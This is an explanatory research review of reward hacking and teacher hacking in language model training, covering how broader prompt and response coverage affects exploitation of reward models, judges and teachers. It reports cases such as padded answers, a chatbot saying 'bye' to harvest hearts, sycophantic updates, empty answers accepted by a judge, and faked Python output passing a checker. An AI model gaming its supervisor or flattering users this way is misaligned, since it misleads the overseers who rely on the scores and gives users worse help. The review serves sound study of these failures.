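# Prompt distribution coverage as a defence against learned proxy exploitation

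## What a supervisor, a proxy and a prompt distribution are

Prompt coverage is how well the prompts used to train a language model represent, in kind and frequency, the prompts it will receive later. Developers can seldom directly measure what they want from a model, so they rely on a supervisor, which is whatever supplies the training signal. It may be a reward model that scores answers, a larger teacher model to copy, or a judge that grades answers against a list of criteria. Most supervisors are themselves models that learned from data, and they make mistakes. A model in training can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of getting better at its task. Researchers have proposed broader prompt coverage as a defence against this common problem.

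In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) give a small example with human raters. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow simple instructions, paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of its answers, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and then trained the language model to score well on that reward model. When asked what most often causes stress, the original model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in a single sentence. The trained model wrote a numbered list with an explanation for every item. The average length of answers rose from 278 characters to 637. The paper gives the second figure in tokens, but this is surely a mistake, since answers were cut off at 300 tokens.

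At first, the crowdworkers preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed reference model in 55% of comparisons, up from 44% for the original model. With further optimisation, the reward-model score kept rising but the human win rate fell.

Length may not be the whole reason for that fall, and the crowdworkers also leaned towards longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared answers of similar length before and after training on a question-answering task, and found only 2% of the overall gain in reward. Nearly all the rest came from the model writing 230 tokens instead of 100. Their raters were simulated, so this is evidence of what the reward model favoured, not of what people thought of the answers.

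### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one or give an answer a numerical score, so reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. Training uses the annotator's choice but not the reason for it. The preferred answer is more up to date, more cautious and much longer, and a reward model could learn to credit any of the three.

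Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^w$ for the answer that the annotator preferred, $y^l$ for the other one, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into a probability through the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training on $n$ pairs then minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^w) - r(x_i, y_i^l)\big).$$

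If both answers get the same score, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss for the pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, its predicted chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score has meaning only in comparison with the others for that prompt. The loss also contains no term for prompts and answers outside the dataset, so the scores the reward model gives them are extrapolations.

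### Optimising a policy against it

The language model in training is the policy, $\pi$: for each prompt it gives a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts the policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

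Here $\rho$ is the distribution of training prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, usually the model before this stage. The first term inside the brackets is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

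Ignoring the practical limits of training, the formula has an exact solution, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by an exponential of the response's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two responses are equally good and start out equally likely, but the reward model overrates one of them by one point. With $\beta = 0.5$, the overrated response ends up $e^2$, or about seven, times as likely as the other. The KL penalty limits this effect, but it penalises useful and useless changes at the same rate.

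Best-of-N applies similar pressure without any training. The system draws N responses from the model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N tends to produce a higher top score, whether or not the response deserves it.

### Distilling a student from a teacher

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually a larger model that is too expensive to run at scale. At each position in a response, both models assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over positions, responses and prompts.

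In "soft" distillation, the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns. If the teacher puts 90% on one word and 8% on another, the student learns both figures, whereas in "hard" distillation it learns only the top choice. The responses can come from a fixed dataset the teacher wrote beforehand, from the teacher as it writes new ones during training, or from the student itself. The method is on-policy when the student writes the responses.

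*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the data cover everything the teacher might write, the loss reaches zero only when the student is identical to the teacher. A student with zero loss therefore has all of the teacher's faults.

### Two learned proxies

A reward model and a teacher are both learned proxies, meaning supervisors that were themselves fitted to data and only approximate the true aim. A reward model approximates human judgement from a limited set of comparisons, and a teacher approximates an ideal expert's responses, also from limited data. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports a clear example of teacher error. On some tasks, more than half the time, teachers gave higher likelihood to reasoning that ended in a wrong answer than to reasoning that ended in a right one.

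A proxy can fail by predicting its training labels badly, or by predicting them well when the labels are a poor record of what developers want. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of the second kind at Meta. The reward model predicted well whether a chatbot user would attach a heart to a message, and the most strongly optimised policy collected 28% more hearts from live users. But people often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and the policy began to say "bye" to users who weren't leaving.

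Similarly, if raters favour answers that endorse what the user already believes, the reward model learns to reward endorsement. Shapira and colleagues derive the conditions under which optimisation then produces more of it. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger among the faults. According to the company's explanation in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

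Proxy exploitation means improving a proxy's score through the proxy's errors while performance on the true aim stops improving or gets worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when the proxy is a reward model, and Tiapkin and colleagues coined "teacher hacking" for the equivalent in distillation.

### Three prompt distributions

A prompt distribution is a collection of inputs together with how often each kind occurs. A single model involves at least three: the prompts developers used to fit the supervisor, the prompts they use to train the policy, and the prompts users send. The two human feedback projects described above show how these can differ.

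| Prompts | *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues) | Meta's chatbot (Han and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| For fitting the supervisor | 10,000 instructions, each with a comparison of two answers | A million examples from real conversations, with hearts on 10% of them (about 0.1% in normal traffic) |
| For training the policy | 20,000 other instructions from the same pool | Separate sets for hearts, helpfulness and safety, each with its own reward model |
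| In use | 805 test instructions, chosen to resemble requests to a public demo | Live conversations |

"Broadening the prompts" can thus mean widening the supervisor's prompts, the policy's prompts, or both. Widening the supervisor's prompts means collecting new judgements, or new training data for a teacher, and it changes the supervisor. Widening the policy's prompts is much easier, because the existing supervisor will score or continue anything, but it corrects none of the supervisor's mistakes. It can also extend training to prompts where the supervisor's outputs are mostly guesses. Han and colleagues found it important to keep each set of training prompts within the domain of its reward model. Theorists describe the mismatch between two distributions with a coverage ratio, which the next section explains.

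Developers mostly don't control the prompts their models receive in use, and habits learned on some training prompts also appear on others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins, beginning with GPT-5.1, partly to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where the rewards unintentionally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The habit also spread to other modes.

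A supervisor also needs response coverage, meaning that its data should represent the responses the trained model gives. Adding more prompts does not automatically improve this. The comparisons in *AlpacaFarm* were all between answers from the original model, which were short. Training doubled their length, so the reward model was then scoring a kind of answer that was rare in its training data, even when the prompt was ordinary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of reward hacking to this problem. It argues that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

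### Catching exploitation with a gold measure

The proxy's score rises whether or not the policy is improving, so experimenters cannot use it to detect exploitation. They need a gold measure, which is a trusted measure of the true aim that is not used in training. Human raters are the obvious choice, but consulting them at every step is expensive.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids the expense of human labels by replacing the humans with a large reward model, whose scores are the truth by definition. The large model labels 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learn from 90% of those labels. The experimenters then optimise a policy against one of the small models and plot both models' scores as the policy moves away from its starting point. If the small model's score keeps rising while the large model's score starts to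 fall, the policy is exploiting the small model.

Tiapkin and colleagues built the same setup for distillation. An "oracle" language model represents the ideal expert, the teacher learns from the oracle, and the student learns from the teacher. Teacher hacking occurs when the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the oracle. A developer who measured only how well the student imitates the teacher would see this as success, which is why *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) argues that developers must assess a teacher's quality outside the distillation loop.

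*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three stronger models from different companies to check a training judge that grades against a checklist. It counts the criteria that the judge has begun to credit but that all three panel members reject.

None of these gold measures is perfectly accurate. A panel misses any error that its members share with the training judge. Judges who follow a checklist also miss any fault in it, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare answers without one too. Simulated raters can also be too consistent. When Dubois and colleagues replaced their crowdworkers with a single GPT-4 prompt, the downturn in win-rate disappeared, and they warn that this would mislead a developer about how long it is safe to optimise.

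Papers also differ on how bad the outcome must be to count as overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only when more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Proxy exploitation is broader and includes cases where the gold measure stalls while proxy reward rises because of the proxy's errors.

Proxy exploitation is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A test for overfitting applies the same measure to new prompts, while a test for exploitation can apply a different measure to the same prompts. A policy may pass the first test and fail the second. In *AlpacaFarm*, for example, the rising reward was an average over evaluation instructions, not training ones, so the policy had learned to raise the reward model's score in a way that generalised. The two faults can also occur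 together, for instance when a student trains for many rounds on a small fixed dataset. An experimenter who tracks only one measure on one set of prompts cannot tell them apart.

More varied data is the standard remedy for overfitting, but it may not prevent exploitation. A wider set of prompts could remove the problem, so that the gold measure keeps rising with the proxy. It could only delay the problem, so that the same downturn comes after more training. Or it could shift the exploitation to prompts that the wider set still leaves out, or to some other error of the supervisor. For example, answers might stop getting longer and start getting more flattering.

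## Which supervisor errors more prompts can correct

Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average but badly wrong on the responses a policy ends up giving, because optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the supervisor's data. How much extra prompts help depends on whether the prompts or the responses have changed.

### The prompt factor and the response factor

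Let $d(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in the supervisor's training data, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability that the reference policy, which wrote the responses in those data, answers $x$ with $y$. Let $d'(x)$ be the probability of the same prompt where the trained policy works, and $\pi(y|x)$ the trained policy's probability of giving the same answer. Theorists compare the two situations with a coverage ratio:

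$$w(x,y) \;=\; \frac{d'(x)}{d(x)} \times \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

Suppose legal questions make up 1% of the supervisor's prompts and 10% of the policy's, so the prompt factor is 10. Suppose also that the trained policy answers half of them with a stock disclaimer, which the reference policy gave once in a thousand answers. The response factor is then 500, and multiplying the two gives a ratio of 5,000. If the developers collect enough comparisons on legal questions to make up 10% of the supervisor's data, the prompt factor falls to 1 but the response factor stays at 500.

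The ratio converts the supervisor's average error on its own data into its average error on the policy's data. If $e(x,y)$ is the error on one pair, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d',\pi}\big[e^2\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{d,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,e^2\big] \;\le\; \big(\max w\big)\;\mathbb{E}_{d,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^2\big].$$

If the largest ratio is 5,000, an average squared error of 0.0001 on the supervisor's data could correspond to an error as large as 0.5 on the policy's data. With perfect prompt coverage ($d' = d$), the limit is 0.05. The prompt factor is then 1 everywhere, but the response factor can still be as large as $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$.

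The calculation assumes that every pair that can occur under the policy had some chance of appearing in the supervisor's data. Otherwise the ratio is infinite and the bound is useless. The maximum is also a pessimistic summary, because a single rare pair can determine it. Some researchers therefore prefer a coverage profile, which records how often the ratio exceeds each level.

### A bad response to a familiar prompt

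Best-of-N shows the response factor at work. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad response to a prompt with probability 1/1000, and the reward model gives that response its top score. The prompt is common in the reward model's data, so the prompt factor is 1. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it turns up among the N draws, which happens with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^N.$$

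This is 1% for N = 10, 9.5% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1000. If every prompt has such a bad response, these are also the failure rates over the whole prompt distribution, however many prompts it contains.

Some rare responses do get top scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one of these studies, a language model judged answers to maths problems, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

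More prompts can help here indirectly, if they come with new labels. Suppose one in 1,000 reference responses is bad, and the developers draw two for each of 10,000 prompts and ask people to compare them. About 20 of the pairs will contain a bad response. If the bad responses have something in common, such as being empty, 20 rejections may be enough to teach the reward model to give such responses low scores on every prompt. But if each prompt has its own bad response, such as a particular false claim, the 20 pairs will correct the reward model's scores on only about 20 prompts. The developers would need to draw about 700 responses to a single prompt for an even chance of seeing its bad response at least once.

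### Errors that average out and errors that stay

A supervisor's mistake is a shared error if it recurs across prompts, as overrating length does, and a prompt-specific error if it differs from prompt to prompt. Adding more prompts affects the two in opposite ways.

Suppose a policy could add a paragraph of padding to every answer without making the answers better or worse. The reward model has a shared bias of 0.3 points in favour of padded answers. On each prompt it also makes an independent error about padding, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Whether the policy learns to pad depends on the average of the total error, including the shared bias, over its training prompts. With $n$ prompts, the prompt-specific part of that average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

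| Prompts | Standard deviation of the prompt-specific part | Shared bias | Chance that the average favours padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | almost 100% |

With one prompt, whether the reward model rewards or penalises padding is close to chance. With 100 prompts, averaging removes nearly all the noise, and the policy almost always learns the exploit. The same averaging would help the developers if padding did real harm. If padding made answers 0.5 points worse, its average effect on the score would settle at −0.2, and adding prompts would make the policy more likely to learn not to pad.

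This example depends on several assumptions, and each of them can fail.

- **The prompt-specific errors are independent.** If each pair of them had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation would never fall below 0.32, however many prompts the developers added.
- **The bias is the same on every prompt.** A reward model might favour padding on essay questions and penalise it on arithmetic. Adding arithmetic prompts would then shrink the average bias, though a policy that can tell the two apart may simply learn to pad the essays.
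- **The policy adopts one habit for all prompts.** A large model that trains many times on the same few prompts can learn a separate trick for each. Best-of-N always selects separately on each prompt, so nothing averages out between prompts.

Selection also turns zero-mean noise into a bias. If the errors on different responses to one prompt are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the largest of 10 is about 1.5 on average, and the largest of 1,000 is about 3.2. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

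A reward model's error on a prompt does no damage if it raises every response's score by the same amount, because only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that policies trained with checkers that used an outdated rule did as well as those trained with an exact checker. The outdated checkers' scores were wrong, but their rankings were nearly right.

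### Random and systematic errors in experiments

The best evidence on which errors more prompts can correct comes from tasks with a known right answer, where a checker marks each response as correct or incorrect. Experimenters can add a chosen kind of error to these marks and still measure true performance. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that how errors are structured matters more than how often they occur.

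In one study, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the maths questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. The rewards on the other 60% of questions were still correct, and the errors had no common direction, so the correct rewards outweighed them on average. With 50% reversed, the model learned nothing. Averaging doesn't explain everything, however, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, when averaging alone should only have slowed its learning.

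Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones. They trained two models to add and subtract strings of decimals, using 32,000 different problems that each appeared once. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. They then made the checker accept any response containing the word "python", whatever its answer. The models learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, and accuracy ended near zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled well below its normal level but did not collapse, since a model can begin with "Certainly!" and still solve the problem.

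Training on 32,000 distinct prompts did not protect the models from a shared error. But these prompts were all of one kind, so the experiment tests the number of prompts much better than their variety. It also shows that a policy doesn't always learn to exploit a shared error. Phrases that were rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers became even rarer during training, so the checker's tendency to favour them did no harm.

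The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed the trained models. One version accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, probably because all its errors pushed the models in the same direction.

Random errors can be harmful too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the checker judged ten features of each response and got each one wrong 15% of the time, so its judgments of about 80% of the responses contained at least one error. The policy's true reward ended at 0.68 when the training method limited the size of each update, and at 0.08 when it didn't.

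### Song and colleagues on offline and online training

The formal results on coverage mostly concern the response factor. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) assumes a single prompt distribution throughout, so the prompt factor is always 1. It examines how much response coverage two training methods need.

One method is RLHF, which is online because the policy writes new responses during training. The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is offline and has no separate reward model. It trains the policy on the stored comparisons, with the loss

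$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l|x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. It does not directly constrain responses outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference policy gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. If the first two are equally good, a policy that keeps the 50–50 split has the lowest possible loss. But so does a policy that gives each of them 5% of the time and the third 90% of the time, because the loss depends only on the relative change in the first two.

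Song and colleagues prove a stricter version of this. They require the DPO policy's implied rewards to be close to the true rewards on average over the reference policy's responses. Even then, a DPO policy can meet the requirement and still put a small probability on a response that the reference policy never gives. The KL divergence is then infinite, so the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

To exclude such cases they need global coverage, which requires that for every possible policy $\pi$,

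$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

For any given response, "every possible policy" includes one that always gives that response, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. This is a very strong condition, because it means $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ can't be smaller than the number of possible responses, and there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

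For RLHF a local condition is enough, in which the ratio has to stay below some constant $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared error of the rewards on the reference policy's responses, the shortfalls from the best achievable value of the objective are at most of order

$$C_{\mathrm{glo}}\,\varepsilon \;\text{ for DPO} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\varepsilon \;\text{ for RLHF}.$$

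The RLHF result assumes that the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$ and that training finds the exact optimum. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then at most $2R'/\beta$, so the local condition needs to hold only within that distance.

Neither theorem covers a change of prompts, which would add the prompt factor to the bound. Nor does either show that $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is small, and Song and colleagues warn that it can be exponentially large. For example, if a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in ten, the response factor is 100,000 even though the KL divergence is only about 1.06. The result that DPO can fail is less dramatic in practice, because real language models give every sequence some tiny probability. This makes the constant in DPO's guarantee finite, but so large that the guarantee is worthless.

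Song and colleagues tested the idea by adding a KL penalty, computed on new responses from the policy, to DPO. The penalty needed no new prompts or human labels. In summarising Reddit posts, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 51%, and its KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49.

Developers can also collect new preference labels on the policy's own responses as it trains. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that each round of labels can bring the policy closer to the target, so that the next round covers the target better, even though the prompts come from the same distribution every time. In their setting, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while any method that uses only comparisons from the original policy improves much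 more slowly. The proof assumes large enough batches, a target the model can represent, and labels that follow the true preferences, so labels from a biased judge would quickly move the policy to the wrong target.

### Why best-of-N can get worse as N grows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse one prompt at a time. Let $\varepsilon^2$ now be the reward model's average squared error over the reference policy's responses to that prompt, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. They compare best-of-N with any better policy $\pi^*$ whose coverage coefficient is $C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]$, the average of the response factor. If N is at least a constant times $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, and $\varepsilon^2$ is at most 1, then best-of-N's shortfall in true reward is at most of order

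$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term rises because more draws also reach rarer responses, which can have larger errors for the same average squared error. For example, suppose an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ comes entirely from one bad response with probability $1/N$. That response's error is then $\sqrt{N}\varepsilon$, and best-of-N will pick it about 63% of the time.

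Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any given N and sufficiently small error, there is a case in which best-of-N loses about as much as the rising term, $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The case can differ for each N, so the theorem doesn't mean that the loss keeps growing with N for every reward model. In the earlier example with a single bad response, the loss can't exceed the harm done by always giving that response.

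In this analysis, extra prompts matter only if training on them makes the reward model more accurate on the prompt in question. The theorem takes $\varepsilon$ as given and doesn't show how it changes with more data. Huang and colleagues also note that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, in which case their bounds are too pessimistic.

Khalaf and colleagues show the effect on a single prompt. They generated 60,000 responses to it and used a proxy that matched the true reward except among its top-scoring responses, which it ranked in reverse order. Under best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N responses, true reward rose with N and then fell. They prove that under fairly general conditions there is at most one such turning point, so a developer can search for the best N. When the proxy misranked only the top 5% of responses, a softer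 selection rule, which sometimes passes over the highest score, gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from around N = 50. Tuning either method this way requires some measurements of the true reward.

### Limiting the response factor

Developers can't cover every possible response, but they can discourage the policy from moving towards responses that the supervisor knows little about, for example with the KL penalty in RLHF. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that whether this penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are. If extreme errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), a policy with a weak enough penalty can reach arbitrarily high true utility. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models the researchers measured looked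 light-tailed, which is encouraging for current practice, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

Pessimism is a more cautious approach that treats uncertain scores as too high. Huang and colleagues' version of best-of-N does this with a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the response factor itself, whereas the KL penalty grows with its logarithm. The method draws N responses and accepts one at random, with a probability that rises linearly with its score above some threshold.

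Suppose that in the earlier example the bad response has probability 1/1000 and a score of 1, all other responses score 0, and the penalty coefficient is 0.1. The best policy gives the bad response 96% of the time under a KL penalty and 1.1% of the time under the chi-squared penalty, and drawing more samples doesn't change this. The comparison somewhat favours the chi-squared penalty, since a larger coefficient would make the KL penalty just as strict here. But *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, shows that in some cases no coefficient gives the KL penalty the same guarantee. With the chi-squared penalty, the data need to cover only the good policy that developers hope to match, whereas without pessimism they generally need to cover every policy that training might produce.

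Pessimistic best-of-N achieves a shortfall of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Its benefits were less consistent in experiments. On grade-school maths problems with 8,192 samples and a small, weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N lowered a Phi-3-Mini model's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic version raised it by 0.9%. With the largest of the four reward models, both methods raised accuracy by about 12 or 13%.

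Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this kind of pessimism too conservative, because it penalises all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They give each response its own uncertainty score $s(x,y)$ and pick the one with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. To get $s$, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses, and use the size of its prediction error on a new response. (Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is another possible source of $s$.) With 512 samples, caution raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 71.5% to 81.1%.

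The small network had trained only on grade-school maths, but it also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of very different reasoning tasks. Ordinary best-of-N's accuracy there fell to 1.7%, and caution raised it to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response did better, at 22.1%. This suggests that using the reward model's scores lowered accuracy overall on those unfamiliar prompts. Most of these results come from one 3-billion-parameter language model and one reward model, so they may not hold for larger systems.

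None of these remedies corrects a bias that the raters share. Suppose raters overrate padded answers by 0.3 points, and padded answers are common in the comparisons. The reward model will learn to overrate them by the same amount, and it will do so more precisely as the raters label more prompts. Both factors in the coverage ratio may be close to 1, and an uncertainty score will be low because the comparisons include many padded answers. Developers would need raters who don't prefer padding, or an explicit correction for length.

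## Distinct prompts in distillation from a fixed dataset

In their study of teacher hacking in distillation, Tiapkin and colleagues varied the number of prompts while keeping the teacher, the student and the total number of responses the same. With fewer prompts, the student ended up further from the true aim. But generating new responses to the same prompts also prevented teacher hacking, so a shortage of prompts can't be the whole explanation.

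### The oracle, the teacher and the student

All the models belong to Google's T5 family of language models, which dates from 2019. The oracle, which stands in for the ideal expert, was Flan-T5-XL (about 3 billion parameters). In the main experiment, the teacher was T5-large (roughly 800 million) and the student was T5-base (roughly 250 million). The student learned from the teacher's token probabilities.

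The prompts were real, and came from three public datasets:

| Task | Dataset | Prompts for distillation | Maximum prompt length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | XSum | 200,000 | 1,024 |
| Translating English into German | WMT-14 | 450,000 | 80 |
| Following instructions | Natural Instructions | 500,000 | 2,048 |

Each run lasted 50 epochs, which means 50 passes through a dataset of that size. Along the way, the experimenters measured the student's distance from the teacher (the proxy) and from the oracle (the gold measure). The distance from the teacher is

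$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d,\;y\sim\pi_t(\cdot|x)}\Big[\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(\cdot|x,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot|x,y_{<i})\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_t$ is the teacher, $\pi_s$ the student, $d$ the prompt distribution and $y_{<i}$ the part of the response before token $i$. To calculate it, the teacher writes a response, and the experimenters add up the gaps between the two models' predictions at every token. For the distance from the oracle, the oracle replaces the teacher throughout, so it also writes the responses.

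The formal definition of teacher hacking follows the student through training. Let $p^{(k)}$ be the student's distribution over responses after $k$ steps, $p_t$ the teacher's and $\rho$ the ideal expert's. Teacher hacking occurs if, as $k$ grows,

$$\mathrm{dist}(p^{(k)},p_t)\ \text{decreases while}\ \mathrm{dist}(p^{(k)},\rho)\ \text{increases}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The oracle gives the first answer 60% of the time, the teacher 80%, and the untrained student 30%. As training moves the student from 30% to 60%, its KL distance from the teacher falls from 0.53 to 0.09, and its distance from the oracle falls from 0.19 to zero. Teacher hacking occurs only as the student moves from 60% to 80%, when its distance from the teacher falls to zero but its distance from the oracle rises to 0.10.

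### Fixed and fresh responses

The standard fixed dataset contained one teacher response per prompt, and training reused the same responses in every epoch. On the summarisation task, the student's distance from the teacher kept falling, while its distance from the oracle fell and then rose. The two distances form a U-shaped curve when plotted against each other.

Tiapkin and colleagues then kept the same prompts but replaced the stored responses with fresh ones. In one version the teacher wrote a new response whenever a prompt came up, and in another the student did. Both distances now fell throughout the run, with no sign of teacher hacking.

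Even with the fixed dataset, the distance from the oracle was stable for the first one to three epochs before the damage appeared, and many developers train no longer than that. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3 was fine-tuned for two epochs and DeepSeek-R1 for two or three, though some projects with small datasets trained for as many as 15.

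The contrast between fixed and fresh responses also appeared in translation and instruction following, and with two other measures of the distance between models. Results were less consistent when the model sizes changed. When T5-base taught the much smaller T5-small, the student's distance from the teacher levelled off while its distance from the oracle rose. Tiapkin and colleagues count this as teacher hacking, although their definition requires the distance from the teacher to fall. When T5-large taught T5-small, both distances rose, which they describe as ordinary overfitting.

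Distillation needs fresh responses only part of the time. When 10% of the training batches contained new responses from the student and the rest came from the fixed dataset, the student's distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising. With 50%, the effect disappeared.

### The same number of responses from fewer prompts

Tiapkin and colleagues varied the number of prompts while keeping the total number of responses the same. The teacher generated two responses to each prompt in a random half of the set, or five to each prompt in a random fifth. In separate runs they kept all the prompts and stored two or three responses to each, which made the dataset larger. They still counted an epoch as one pass through the original number of examples, so the amount of training did not change.

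For summarisation, 50 epochs work out as follows:

| Dataset | Distinct prompts | Stored responses | Uses of each prompt | Uses of each response | Distance from the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, one response | 200,000 | 200,000 | 50 | 50 | Falls, then rises |
| Half the prompts, two responses | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 50 | Worse |
| A fifth of the prompts, five responses | 40,000 | 200,000 | 250 | 50 | Worst |
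| All prompts, two responses | 200,000 | 400,000 | 50 | 25 | Better than with one |
| All prompts, three responses | 200,000 | 600,000 | 50 | About 17 | Better still |
| All prompts, fresh responses | 200,000 | None | 50 | 1 | Keeps falling |

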